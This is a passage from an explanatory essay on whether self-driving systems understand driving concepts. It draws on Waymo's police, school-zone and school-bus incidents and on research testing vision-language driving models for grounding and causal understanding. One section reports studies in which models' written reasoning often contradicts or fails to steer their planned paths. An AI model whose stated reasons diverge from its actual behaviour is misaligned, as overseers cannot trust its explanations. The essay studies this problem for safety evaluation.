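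On Brandom's account of concepts, the defect is strong evidence that the old software didn't grasp "stop", because grasping it includes knowing to stay stopped until told otherwise. That judgment may be too harsh if the software's memory usually worked and failed only in one unusual case. The recall reports mention a single collision and give no count of the times the cars waited correctly.

### When patrol cars give the order

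On 6 November, the day Waymo finished installing that update, one of its cars met police who were directing traffic without hand signals. Potter describes the incident, on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold traffic behind their patrol cars, so that a crew could clear debris. The Waymo car came up to the stopped vehicles and tried to get round them. A passenger in the front row filmed it edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and pausing. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo car returned to the queue.

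Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder. Hogan writes that it tried to "blow right by", which is hard to reconcile with the hesitation Potter describes. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterwards, so the officers had to improvise.

The traffic break isn't evidence that the update failed. According to Claims Journal, that recall dealt with manual commands at intersections. On the freeway, police gave the order by placing patrol cars across the lanes with their lights on, so there was no gesture for the software to recognize or retain.

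As with the street sweeper, a planner that picks the path with the lowest penalty could easily go around the patrol cars. But the road ahead is empty because the police have cleared it, and people may be walking on it. The car needed to recognize that the patrol cars were there to keep the road clear, or at least to treat them as a reason to stay back.

The car eventually stopped, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because a cruiser was in the gap by then and a car that simply avoids solid objects would have stopped for a skip too. Its earlier move towards the gap, while it was still open, is more informative. The hesitation might mean that the software had registered something unusual about the police cars, or it might have been because the gap was narrow.

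Many people don't know what a traffic break is either. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, and was "plenty confused" the first time a patrol car zigzagged across the lanes ahead with its lights on. But Hogan slowed down and stayed behind it, reasoning that the officer probably didn't want other drivers to race past. A newcomer can respond correctly without knowing the manoeuvre's name or rules, because they know that police have authority on the road and that flashing lights mean drivers should pay attention. If they are still unsure, they can wait and see what other drivers do.

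Software could learn to do the same. An engineer could raise the penalty for passing any police vehicle with its lights on, or train the system to wait when several drivers have stopped for no visible reason. Either change would probably have kept the Waymo car in the queue on Interstate 280. Each would need exceptions, since drivers are often supposed to pass a patrol car parked with its lights flashing beside a broken-down vehicle.

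Some human drivers would no doubt try the shoulder too, but they would know they were disobeying the police. Hogan doubts the Waymo car would have hit anything if it had got through, because the cars are good at avoiding obstacles. The danger would have been to a crew who believed the road was closed. Hogan has seen one officer hold back six lanes with a single car. That leaves drivers plenty of room to pass, so it works only if they choose to stay back.

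## What do driving systems make of children and school buses?

A stopped school bus holds traffic back much as that single patrol car did, even though a car could get round its stop arm and the road beside it often looks empty. Drivers wait because a child they can't see may walk out from in front of the bus. Near a school, careful drivers act on many such guesses. They brake when a ball rolls out between two parked cars, because a child may be chasing it, and they expect a door to open when a car stops outside the gates at half past eight.

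Driving software has to allow for people whom no sensor has detected, such as a child who was already behind a van when the car turned into the street. The officer in the November recall was visible before something blocked the view, so the software could have stored the officer's position and instruction, but it can have no such record of the child.

### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

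Software can do some of this without any concept of a child. An engineer can make it treat every hidden space as one that a pedestrian might step out of, and choose a speed from which the car could still stop. Let d be the distance to the nearest such space, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the rate at which the car slows. A speed v is low enough if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

If the hidden space is 15 metres ahead and the car brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a machine that reacts in half a second could travel at about 25 mph and still stop in time. A person who takes a second and a half to react would have to drive at about 16 mph. Both reaction times are illustrative. A machine with quick reactions can therefore drive past the same van faster than a person can, at no extra risk.

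Taken literally, though, this rule would bring traffic to a halt. When a car passes a row of parked vehicles, the next gap is always a metre or two away, and no practical speed is low enough. The planner has to account for how likely someone is to step out, which is much more likely outside a primary school in the morning than in a retail park at midnight.

A network could learn to associate higher risk with school signs, crossing guards and certain hours, or simply copy human drivers who slow down near schools. Such a system might handle most schools very well, but it would probably do worse near an ice-cream van or a children's party in a side street, where the usual signs are missing. A person who has never driven past either can still work out that children will be nearby and won't be paying attention to traffic.

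A ball rolling into the road is a similar case. Few recordings are likely to show one with a child behind it, and a network that had learned to link the two might brake for footballs but not for a runaway kite or a radio-controlled car. A tester could replace the ball with each of these toys, and then with a windblown plastic bag, which a child is unlikely to chase. A person who brakes because children run after toys would respond to the ball, the kite and the car but ignore the bag.

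### Detecting children

Older pedestrian detectors used in research were noticeably worse at detecting children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which two people had labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult. On average, the share of children the detectors missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults they missed. The gap was about 1 point for gender and about half a point for skin tone.

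Children are shorter than adults, so they fill fewer pixels at the same distance, which may account for part of the gap. Comparing children and adults who appear equally tall in the image would show how much. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them, so their result doesn't cover a child half hidden by a parked car.

A newer test, in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), addresses that problem, though it doesn't compare ages. It measured how well eight detectors, including three recent general-purpose models, detected pedestrians whose bodies were partly hidden. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. This matters on a street of parked cars, because a bonnet hides a pedestrian's legs first and may hide most of a small child.

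Like the scores for cones, these scores come from camera images alone and don't measure how often a robotaxi misses a child. Even software that detected every child could still misjudge what a child will do. If it predicts a seven-year-old's movements as it would an adult's, it may expect the child to wait at the kerb for a gap in the traffic.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, is still looking for the cause, but its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) sets out the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a street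 where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road, passing in front of that vehicle and behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records list the incident as the second time a Waymo vehicle made contact with a child.

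Detection seems to have worked. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also says that, under its model of human driving, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

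In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that this comparison starts too late. He says a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the girl came into view, because a child emerging from between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

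The car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling below about 15.9 mph and had braked just as hard from the same distance. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9.

The human driver in Waymo's model reduces the square of the car's speed by only 17² − 14² = 93 before impact. If that driver also brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the whole difference between hitting the child at 6 mph and at 14 mph comes from braking about 0.3 seconds later. With the same slower reaction, a driver approaching at less than about 12 mph would also have stopped before reaching her. So Waymo can be right that its car reacted faster than a person would, and Koopman can also be right that a careful person would not have hit her, if that person would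 have been driving below about 12 mph rather than at 17.

Waymo's model of a human driver could not settle whether a person would have slowed down earlier than the automated car. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe the model, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. It sets a high standard for attention, since it represents a driver who is always attentive, which no real person is. But it starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the emergency, including its speed. In simulations of 16 conflicts based on real fatal crashes, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10, which is evidence only about emergency responses.

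Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says the model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks. The news report *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) confirms that the 14 mph figure came from the older model. An obvious next step would be to run the Santa Monica scene through the new one, though people outside the company would want to check the result. Waymo employed four of the researchers behind the method, according to the competing-interests statement in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025).

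NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency will also examine how the system is meant to behave around schools and whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

Some of the facts favour Waymo. The car was well under the 25 mph limit there, and police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA says she came from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, citing video, says vehicles were queued at a stop sign, which is a less obvious place for a child to get out.

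The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. If the planner raised its target speed because the zone had ended, it followed the sign correctly, but the children and the queue were on both sides of the boundary. A driver who had slowed down because of the children would have had no reason to speed up there.

Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether the car was doing 17 mph because of the school or because it was still speeding up after the turn. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Engineers could also replay the approach in a simulator with the crossing guard and the other children removed. If the car's speed stayed the same, the guard and those children had no effect on its speed.

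### Why stopped cars drove past school buses

The failures around school buses are different, because in many of them the cars began to do the right thing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an encounter in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away down the other side.

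Waymo explained such behaviour in recall 25E084, which it filed that December for 3,067 vehicles. According to the report NHTSA published, the fault developed like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out.
2. Software that Waymo had released on 20 August, and deployed widely in mid-September, used a changed method to predict what other road users intended to do.
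3. From those predictions, the system sometimes wrongly concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. An older feature, designed to keep the car out of the way of such vehicles, then moved it off while the bus's signals were still active.

Waymo doesn't explain how the new predictions led to the wrong conclusion in step 3. One possibility is that the software doesn't connect the extended stop arm with the fact that the bus is standing still. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car near a bus is blocking it 2 per cent of the time, that the bus is independently loading or unloading 10 per cent of the time, and that it stands still only for these reasons. The bus will then be standing still 11.8 per cent of the time, and the car will be blocking it in about 17 per cent of those cases. But if the stop arm is out, loading or unloading is enough to explain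 why the bus isn't moving, so the chance that the car is blocking it goes back down to 2 per cent. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Software that detected the arm but didn't use it when judging why the bus was standing still would leave the estimate at 17 per cent.

Whatever the mechanism, being in the way would not have been a reason for the car to move, because the bus had stopped for the children and would stay stopped until they were clear.

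The detection worked, and so did the feature that makes way for priority vehicles, which is useful when an ambulance comes up behind. These parts failed only in combination with the others. The software that judged whether the car was blocking the bus, however, got it wrong. An engineer who tested each part separately might still have passed them all, and the new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average.

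Waymo says the feature had existed for some time and that the trouble appeared only with the August release. The earlier software therefore stopped for buses and stayed stopped, so a tester who looked only at behaviour would have concluded that it understood the rule. But nothing in it reliably ranked waiting for children above getting out of a bus's way, and the two had not conflicted often enough for anyone to notice. On Brandom's account, this is a gap in the concept of "stop" itself, like the one in the officer recall.

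Waymo can fairly say that it found the fault quickly. Its first known event was on the same day as the Atlanta encounter, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It also argued that the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability matters, but lidar can't detect a child hidden in front of the bus.

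### Violations after the fix

The remedy stopped the system from prioritizing making way over remaining stopped for a school bus, and included other improvements around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

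The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, says this is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

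Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because somebody has to record a violation before a citation can be issued, and schools close for the summer. It is stronger evidence in Austin, where at least some buses have cameras that film passing cars.

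NHTSA's "most" is also hard to interpret, because the agency keeps the total confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and perhaps 16 school weeks passed between the end of the update and the end of March. If all the incidents fell within those two periods and 60 per cent came after the fix, the weekly rate would have dropped only from 4.4 to about 3.8 per cent of the total. With more cars on the road, the rate per car would have dropped further, but that would still be a poor result for a fix meant to remove the cause.

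The later incidents may have had other causes, however. The recalled fault was not involved in one on 12 January 2026, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. The car stopped, and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

NHTSA had already asked for much of the information it would need to tell these explanations apart. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a failure rate from the list of violations. It also asked for video of each incident, the car's planned path, the movements it had predicted for others, and a short explanation of each decision. If the cars still predicted after November 2025 that stopped buses were about to pull away, Waymo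 changed how the cars respond to that mistaken prediction but did not correct the prediction itself.

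## Do driving models act on causes, or only describe them?

NHTSA can ask Waymo what a car predicted and why it moved. Most researchers can't, so they experiment on models they can download and run. Many use counterfactual tests, which change one thing in the input and check whether the output changes as it should. If a model brakes because of a pedestrian, it should stop braking when researchers erase the pedestrian from the image.

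Accuracy alone can't settle the matter, because a model can predict a human driver's next move almost perfectly while responding to the wrong thing.

### Right predictions from the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem with two imagined networks that learn to copy the same human driver. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network has more information but drives worse, because it learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

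A made-up example shows why ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A network that repeats what the driver did in the previous frame is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.7 per cent accurate. When it drives by itself, it never brakes, because it never has a previous frame of braking to repeat.

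De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, for instance by displaying the player's previous move on the screen. They corrected it by letting the network act, or by consulting an expert, to find out which inputs mattered. In Pearl's terms, they added interventions to the passive recordings.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a different hidden fault. They trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers was incoherent, with streets that don't exist and some that ran in impossible directions. When the researchers forced detours by overriding about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random routes instead of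 efficient ones handled detours much better.

Both results are dated. The 2019 networks were tiny by today's standards, and the taxi network processed only sequences of turns, not images, so we can't use them to estimate how often current driving models go wrong in these ways. They do show that a model can score well on ordinary journeys despite having a bad map, which matters for work zones because they force detours.

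### Does the answer depend on the picture?

An answer or action is grounded when it depends on what is in the scene rather than on habit or the wording of a question. The bluntest test of grounding is to remove the image.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave the models clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera), and plain black images. On open-ended questions about what might happen next and how to drive safely, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, kept about 95 per cent of its score when the images were black. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, it got 59.0 per cent right with clean images and 59.5 per cent with black ones. People got 93.3 per cent right with clean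 images, so the images contained the answers.

These results are partly due to the questions. In the dataset that supplies DriveBench's scenes, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's own next move. DriveBench rebalanced the choices, but many questions still named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, which was often enough for a good guess. Another AI model, GPT-3.5, graded the open-ended answers and may have given too much credit for safe generalities such as keeping one's distance.

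Some models did depend on the picture. When it was replaced with a black image, the accuracy of the largest version of Qwen2-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing among three options. The model may have been declining to answer, which would be sensible but would still count as wrong. Several models replied that they could not tell when the question mentioned the damage to the image, but they rarely said so otherwise.

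Newer models seem to use the picture more. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on degraded images. Glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent on questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were. Its score hardly changed on questions from French driving-theory tests, which also draw on general driving knowledge.

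The model's confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. On questions about objects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 with glare. If all of that gap was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 92 per cent with clean images and 93 per cent with glare. The confidence of such a model would not warn a driving system that glare had made the answers less accurate.

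Changing the scene tests a model more precisely than hiding it. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added artificial fog, rain or snow to photographs of clear days. They asked six small open models the same yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average, the models changed 29 per cent of their answers, ranging from 13 per cent for Moondream 2B to 39 per cent for PaliGemma 3B.

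The right figure is hard to determine because many answers should stay the same. Fog, for example, is a reason to turn on the headlights, but it doesn't change what a red light means. The measure also counts changes from right to wrong. Moondream's low figure looks like a fault, though, because the model answered yes too often. It got 76.0 per cent of the weather questions right when the correct answer was yes, but 46.5 per cent when it was no. On clear days, when most precautions are unnecessary, it got only 36.6 per cent right.

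Most of the six models also did poorly on questions containing the word "not". When the team negated the weather questions, five models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73 per cent. This is a problem with language as much as with vision, and it won't necessarily affect a car that doesn't have to answer questions in words.

The results for junctions are more relevant to driving. Moondream answered 82 per cent of questions about visible objects correctly but only 34 per cent of those about hazards. PaliGemma scored 78 and 38 per cent. These models could identify a pedestrian or a traffic light without inferring what it meant for the driver, just as a car might detect a row of cones and still drive past it. But InternVL3 8B scored 87 and 81 per cent, so even a small model can do well on both kinds of question.

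### Knowing when the evidence has run out

A driver must also notice when they haven't seen enough, as when a lorry hides a traffic officer. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested models for this using pairs of inputs with the same question, moment and true answer. One input is complete, and the other lacks something needed to justify the answer, such as the history that would show whether a vehicle is moving. A model passes only if it answers correctly from the complete input and declines to answer from the incomplete one.

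Five models still answered for 30 to 71 per cent of the incomplete inputs. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about motion for 83 per cent of complete inputs but passed only 1 per cent of the pairs, because it almost always gave an answer, even without the evidence for one.

This habit was easy to change. Nguyen and colleagues trained two of the models on about 13,000 such pairs, then tested them on new scenes. The share of pairs passed rose from 44 to 82 per cent for Gemma-4-12B and from 17 to 82 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. The test used the same six kinds of question as the training, so the models may have learned which gaps matter for those questions and might still guess about an officer behind a lorry. Even so, the gains are real evidence that such models don't inevitably guess.

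Locating the evidence and answering correctly were separate skills. Before any of this training, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly located everything relevant to a question 47 per cent of the time. It often found the right vehicle and then gave an answer the images couldn't support.

### Does the stated reason steer the car?

If a vision-language-action model outputs the sentence "I am slowing for a worker", that sentence may have helped produce the slower path or may only accompany it.

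Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training several versions of the same model on about 50,000 recorded driving moments, giving each version different information. The full version received camera images, the car's speed and recent movements, and its route. It wrote out its reasoning and then planned the next three seconds of driving. The table gives a simulator's driving score out of 100, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the share of plans that led to a collision.

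| What the model had to work with | Driving score | Distance from the human path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, speed, history and route, with written reasoning | 92.4 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 92.6 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Speed, history and route only | 92.5 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.2 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

The model without cameras planned as well as the models with them. The car's speed and history came from a human driver who could see the road, so if the driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, the model could continue the braking. The car's recent movements play the same role as the brake light in de Haan's example. Three seconds is also a short time, and the other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

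The images contained useful information, since the version of the model that had little else still scored 79.2. But when Song and colleagues gave the full model images of a contradictory scene, its score dropped by only 0.1. It had probably learned to do without the images because its training seldom required them. Replacing the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the score by 0.2.

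Small changes to the car's reported motion had a much larger effect. When the team gave one version of the model a false reading that the car was drifting sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the drift would have carried the car. When they mirrored the car's recent path, so that a move to the left became a move to the right, the planned manoeuvre switched sides, but the written reasoning still supported the correct side in every sample the team inspected.

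Song and colleagues had trained these models themselves, so their training method might have caused the fault. A year later, Manalu and colleagues tested four published models by editing the reasoning each model had written and then having the model plan again. They measured how much farther the path moved, on average, than it did after a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, and the table gives the results as percentages of that effect.

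| Model | Cameras blanked | Decision rewritten to say something else | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 3.28 m | 0.64 m (19%) | 0.01 m (under 1%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3.24 m | 0.48 m (15%) | 0.22 m (7%) |
| AutoVLA | 2.58 m | 0.26 m (10%) | 0.67 m (26%) |
| ORION | 2.41 m | No more than a rewording | 0.18 m (7%) |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes, so its row is only roughly comparable.)

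Unlike the models in the earlier study, all four depended heavily on their cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, two research models, the presence of reasoning text mattered more than its content. AutoVLA's path moved more than twice as far when the reasoning was removed as when it was replaced with a different recommendation. The paths of NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models responded more to the content.

Even so, no edit to the content of the text moved a path more than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. This may be weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because blanking the cameras removes the lane, the traffic and everything else at once, so changing a single sentence should have a smaller effect. A well-designed system should also follow the cameras when they conflict with the text, for example when they show a stopped truck on the right and the edited text puts it on the left.

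Manalu and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, whose results are harder to dismiss. They took scenes where a model's own, unedited reasoning said that it would move left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. Some of these mismatches may not be real contradictions, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it was heading. But bends should affect paths described as "left" and "right" alike, so the "left" paths should still have ended further left overall. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median sideways end positions of the two groups were one centimetre apart. In one of the mismatches, the model had written that it would nudge right to clear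 construction barricades.

For three of the models, the researchers also found 425 cases in which the reasoning mentioned a removable object, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to erase it along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasoning consistently left out the object, so in this respect it was well grounded in the image, but the planned path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" after the truck was erased, but its planned path stayed almost the same. The paper describes such mismatches but does not count them.

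### A pedestrian at a green light

A driver at a junction has to know which of the many visible things make a difference. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested this with an approach to a green light. A pedestrian stands beside the crossing, and a car is parked on the right. The benchmark sorts visible things into three kinds:

- An active object is one whose absence over the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. Here it is the green light.
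- A dormant object makes no difference now but could begin to within half a second, through a single physically possible change. Here it is the pedestrian, who might step out.
- A distractor is visible but has no plausible way of affecting what the car is doing. Here it is the parked car.

A detector could label all of these correctly without registering any difference between them. The benchmark tests for that difference with 7,285 questions based on Pearl's levels of causation. One question might be what would change if the light turned red, and another might be whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red.

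The categories depend on the driver as well as the scene. If the driver had slowed down because of the pedestrian, the pedestrian would be labelled active. Nobody can observe what a driver would have done in an altered scene, so the labels are a matter of judgement. An AI model drafted them and people reviewed every scene. They corrected 46 per cent of the drafts, most often because the AI had treated something irrelevant as a cause. A later check of 365 finished questions found errors in fewer than 1 per cent. The scheme covers only what is visible, so a child hidden behind a van gets no label.

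Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general ones. Guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from NVIDIA, scored highest, at 70.6 per cent, and the best driving model scored 69.3. Four driving models did worse than chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9 per cent. Scores that low suggest a systematic bias towards wrong answers or trouble with the answer format, since the test counted a reply as wrong if its software couldn't read it.

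Training for driving seems partly responsible for the low scores. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, which has the same language backbone. But OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 points lower than its general counterpart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training. Scores fell most when the rewards tied the model's reasoning to familiar driving paths, and least when its answers were graded separately from its driving.

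Across the 13 models, the team found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the share of correct answers and the error in the planned path. But with so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5 by the usual approximation, so good answers and good paths may still be related.

Results for individual models are better evidence that skill at answering questions can differ from skill at planning a path. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. WiseAD answered only 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but when the researchers described a change to the scene and asked for a new path, it was the only model that adjusted its path in reasonable proportion to the change. Others kept to the original path, swerved wildly or stopped.

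In this last test, a model that didn't react wasn't necessarily wrong. The test changed only the text, so a prompt might say that the light was red while the image still showed green. Software also generated the reference paths, since no human had driven the altered scenes. A large error could therefore mean that the model had produced a different but acceptable response.

### What the models contain

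A model that answers wrongly may still hold the right information. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, looked for it inside five small models, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make pairs of images that were identical except for one thing, such as a pedestrian in the road. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on the numbers that the model computes internally for each image. If f is the list of these numbers, the probe calculates

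z = w·f + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and answers "pedestrian" if z is above zero. A probe this simple has little scope to work anything out for itself. If it succeeds on images from a simulated town that it has never encountered, the model must already have separated scenes with a pedestrian from scenes without one.

At distances of 5 to 20 metres, the probes detected a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly. Most probes trained on simulated pedestrians at about 5 metres also worked on real photographs. To test whether this information affects a model's output, the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers along the direction that the probe had found and asked for a description of the image. In one case the description no longer mentioned a person who was plainly in the road, but the rest of it stayed accurate. In another, the model described one traffic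 barrel as a pair of cones.

This is better evidence of a concept than a correct answer would be, because the researchers could change the model's description of one object without changing the rest. However, they changed the model's descriptions, not its driving. The same study also found that the probes became less accurate at 30 to 50 metres, and a car at 30 mph covers 50 metres in under four seconds. A pedestrian's walking direction was hardly recoverable at any distance, even though a driver needs to know whether a child at the kerb is facing the road. Direction is harder to judge from a single image than from video, but people can usually tell from the pedestrian's body.

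Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a wrong answer. Either the information never reaches the model's last layer, or it does but the model fails to connect it with the words. More or sharper images would help with missing information but might not help with a faulty connection. A model with extra training on driving questions and one trained for spatial reasoning both showed some of these failures.

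Other researchers build a learned simulator, often called a world model, into the driving system. It predicts how a scene will develop after each of several actions the car might take, so the planner can compare the results. This is a software version of Craik's small-scale model. Tang and colleagues describe one, World4Drive, that scored 85.1 on a planning benchmark without human labels for the objects in the scene. They warn that a prediction can look realistic but still be wrong about the distances or behaviour on which safety depends. A simulator trained on recorded traffic also has few examples of cars setting off against a STOP sign.

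Another system in the same survey, OneVL, replaces most of the written reasoning with internal numbers. It scored 88.8 on its planning test, against 88.3 for a version that wrote its reasoning out, and took 4.5 seconds instead of 6.6. Both are far too slow to steer a car directly. The comparison suggests that a model can keep any benefit of written reasoning without writing most of it out.

Training can also strengthen the link between a model's stated reason and its path. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models they tested share an architecture, but only the later one was trained with rewards. When the researchers replaced the stated decision with one from another scene, the older model's path moved by 0.07 metres and the newer one's by 0.48 metres. NVIDIA's published reward scheme includes a check that the path matches the stated decision, which probably explains much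 of the difference. Song and colleagues also trained with rewards and found no such improvement, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and a correctly formatted answer, without checking whether the path agreed with the reasoning.

When the newer Alpamayo named a side, it still ended up there less than half the time, and it did badly on the causal questions. A closer link between a model's stated reasons and its path is useful only if the reasons are right, because the link also gives mistaken reasons more influence over the car.

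### From research models to robotaxis

None of these experiments tested a robotaxi company's own system. Most of the models are open, fairly small and built for research, and they ran on recorded or simulated scenes. Alpamayo is the closest to a commercial product, but only smaller models trained using it will run in cars. In Waymo's cars, the vision-language model only supplies hints.

The brake-light problem is the most likely of these faults to carry over to other models, because it comes from copying recorded drivers rather than from any particular model. Training in closed-loop simulation can help correct it. A planner that waits for evidence of braking before it brakes will soon hit something in the simulation, and the penalty trains it to use the cameras. Outsiders can't tell how thoroughly this has worked in any given fleet, but a company could find out by running the same kind of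 test on its own planner. For example, it could change only the face of a flagger's sign from STOP to SLOW and measure how the planner's path changes, which none of the experiments here did.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't affect its driving, that is weak evidence about how the rest of the system works. People misreport their reasons too. A driver may brake at a flicker of movement beside a parked van and later say, sincerely, that they saw a child. The explanation is wrong, but the driver responded to the right part of the scene. A network could likewise use an accurate internal model to plan a good path from camera images, yet produce an unrelated explanation.

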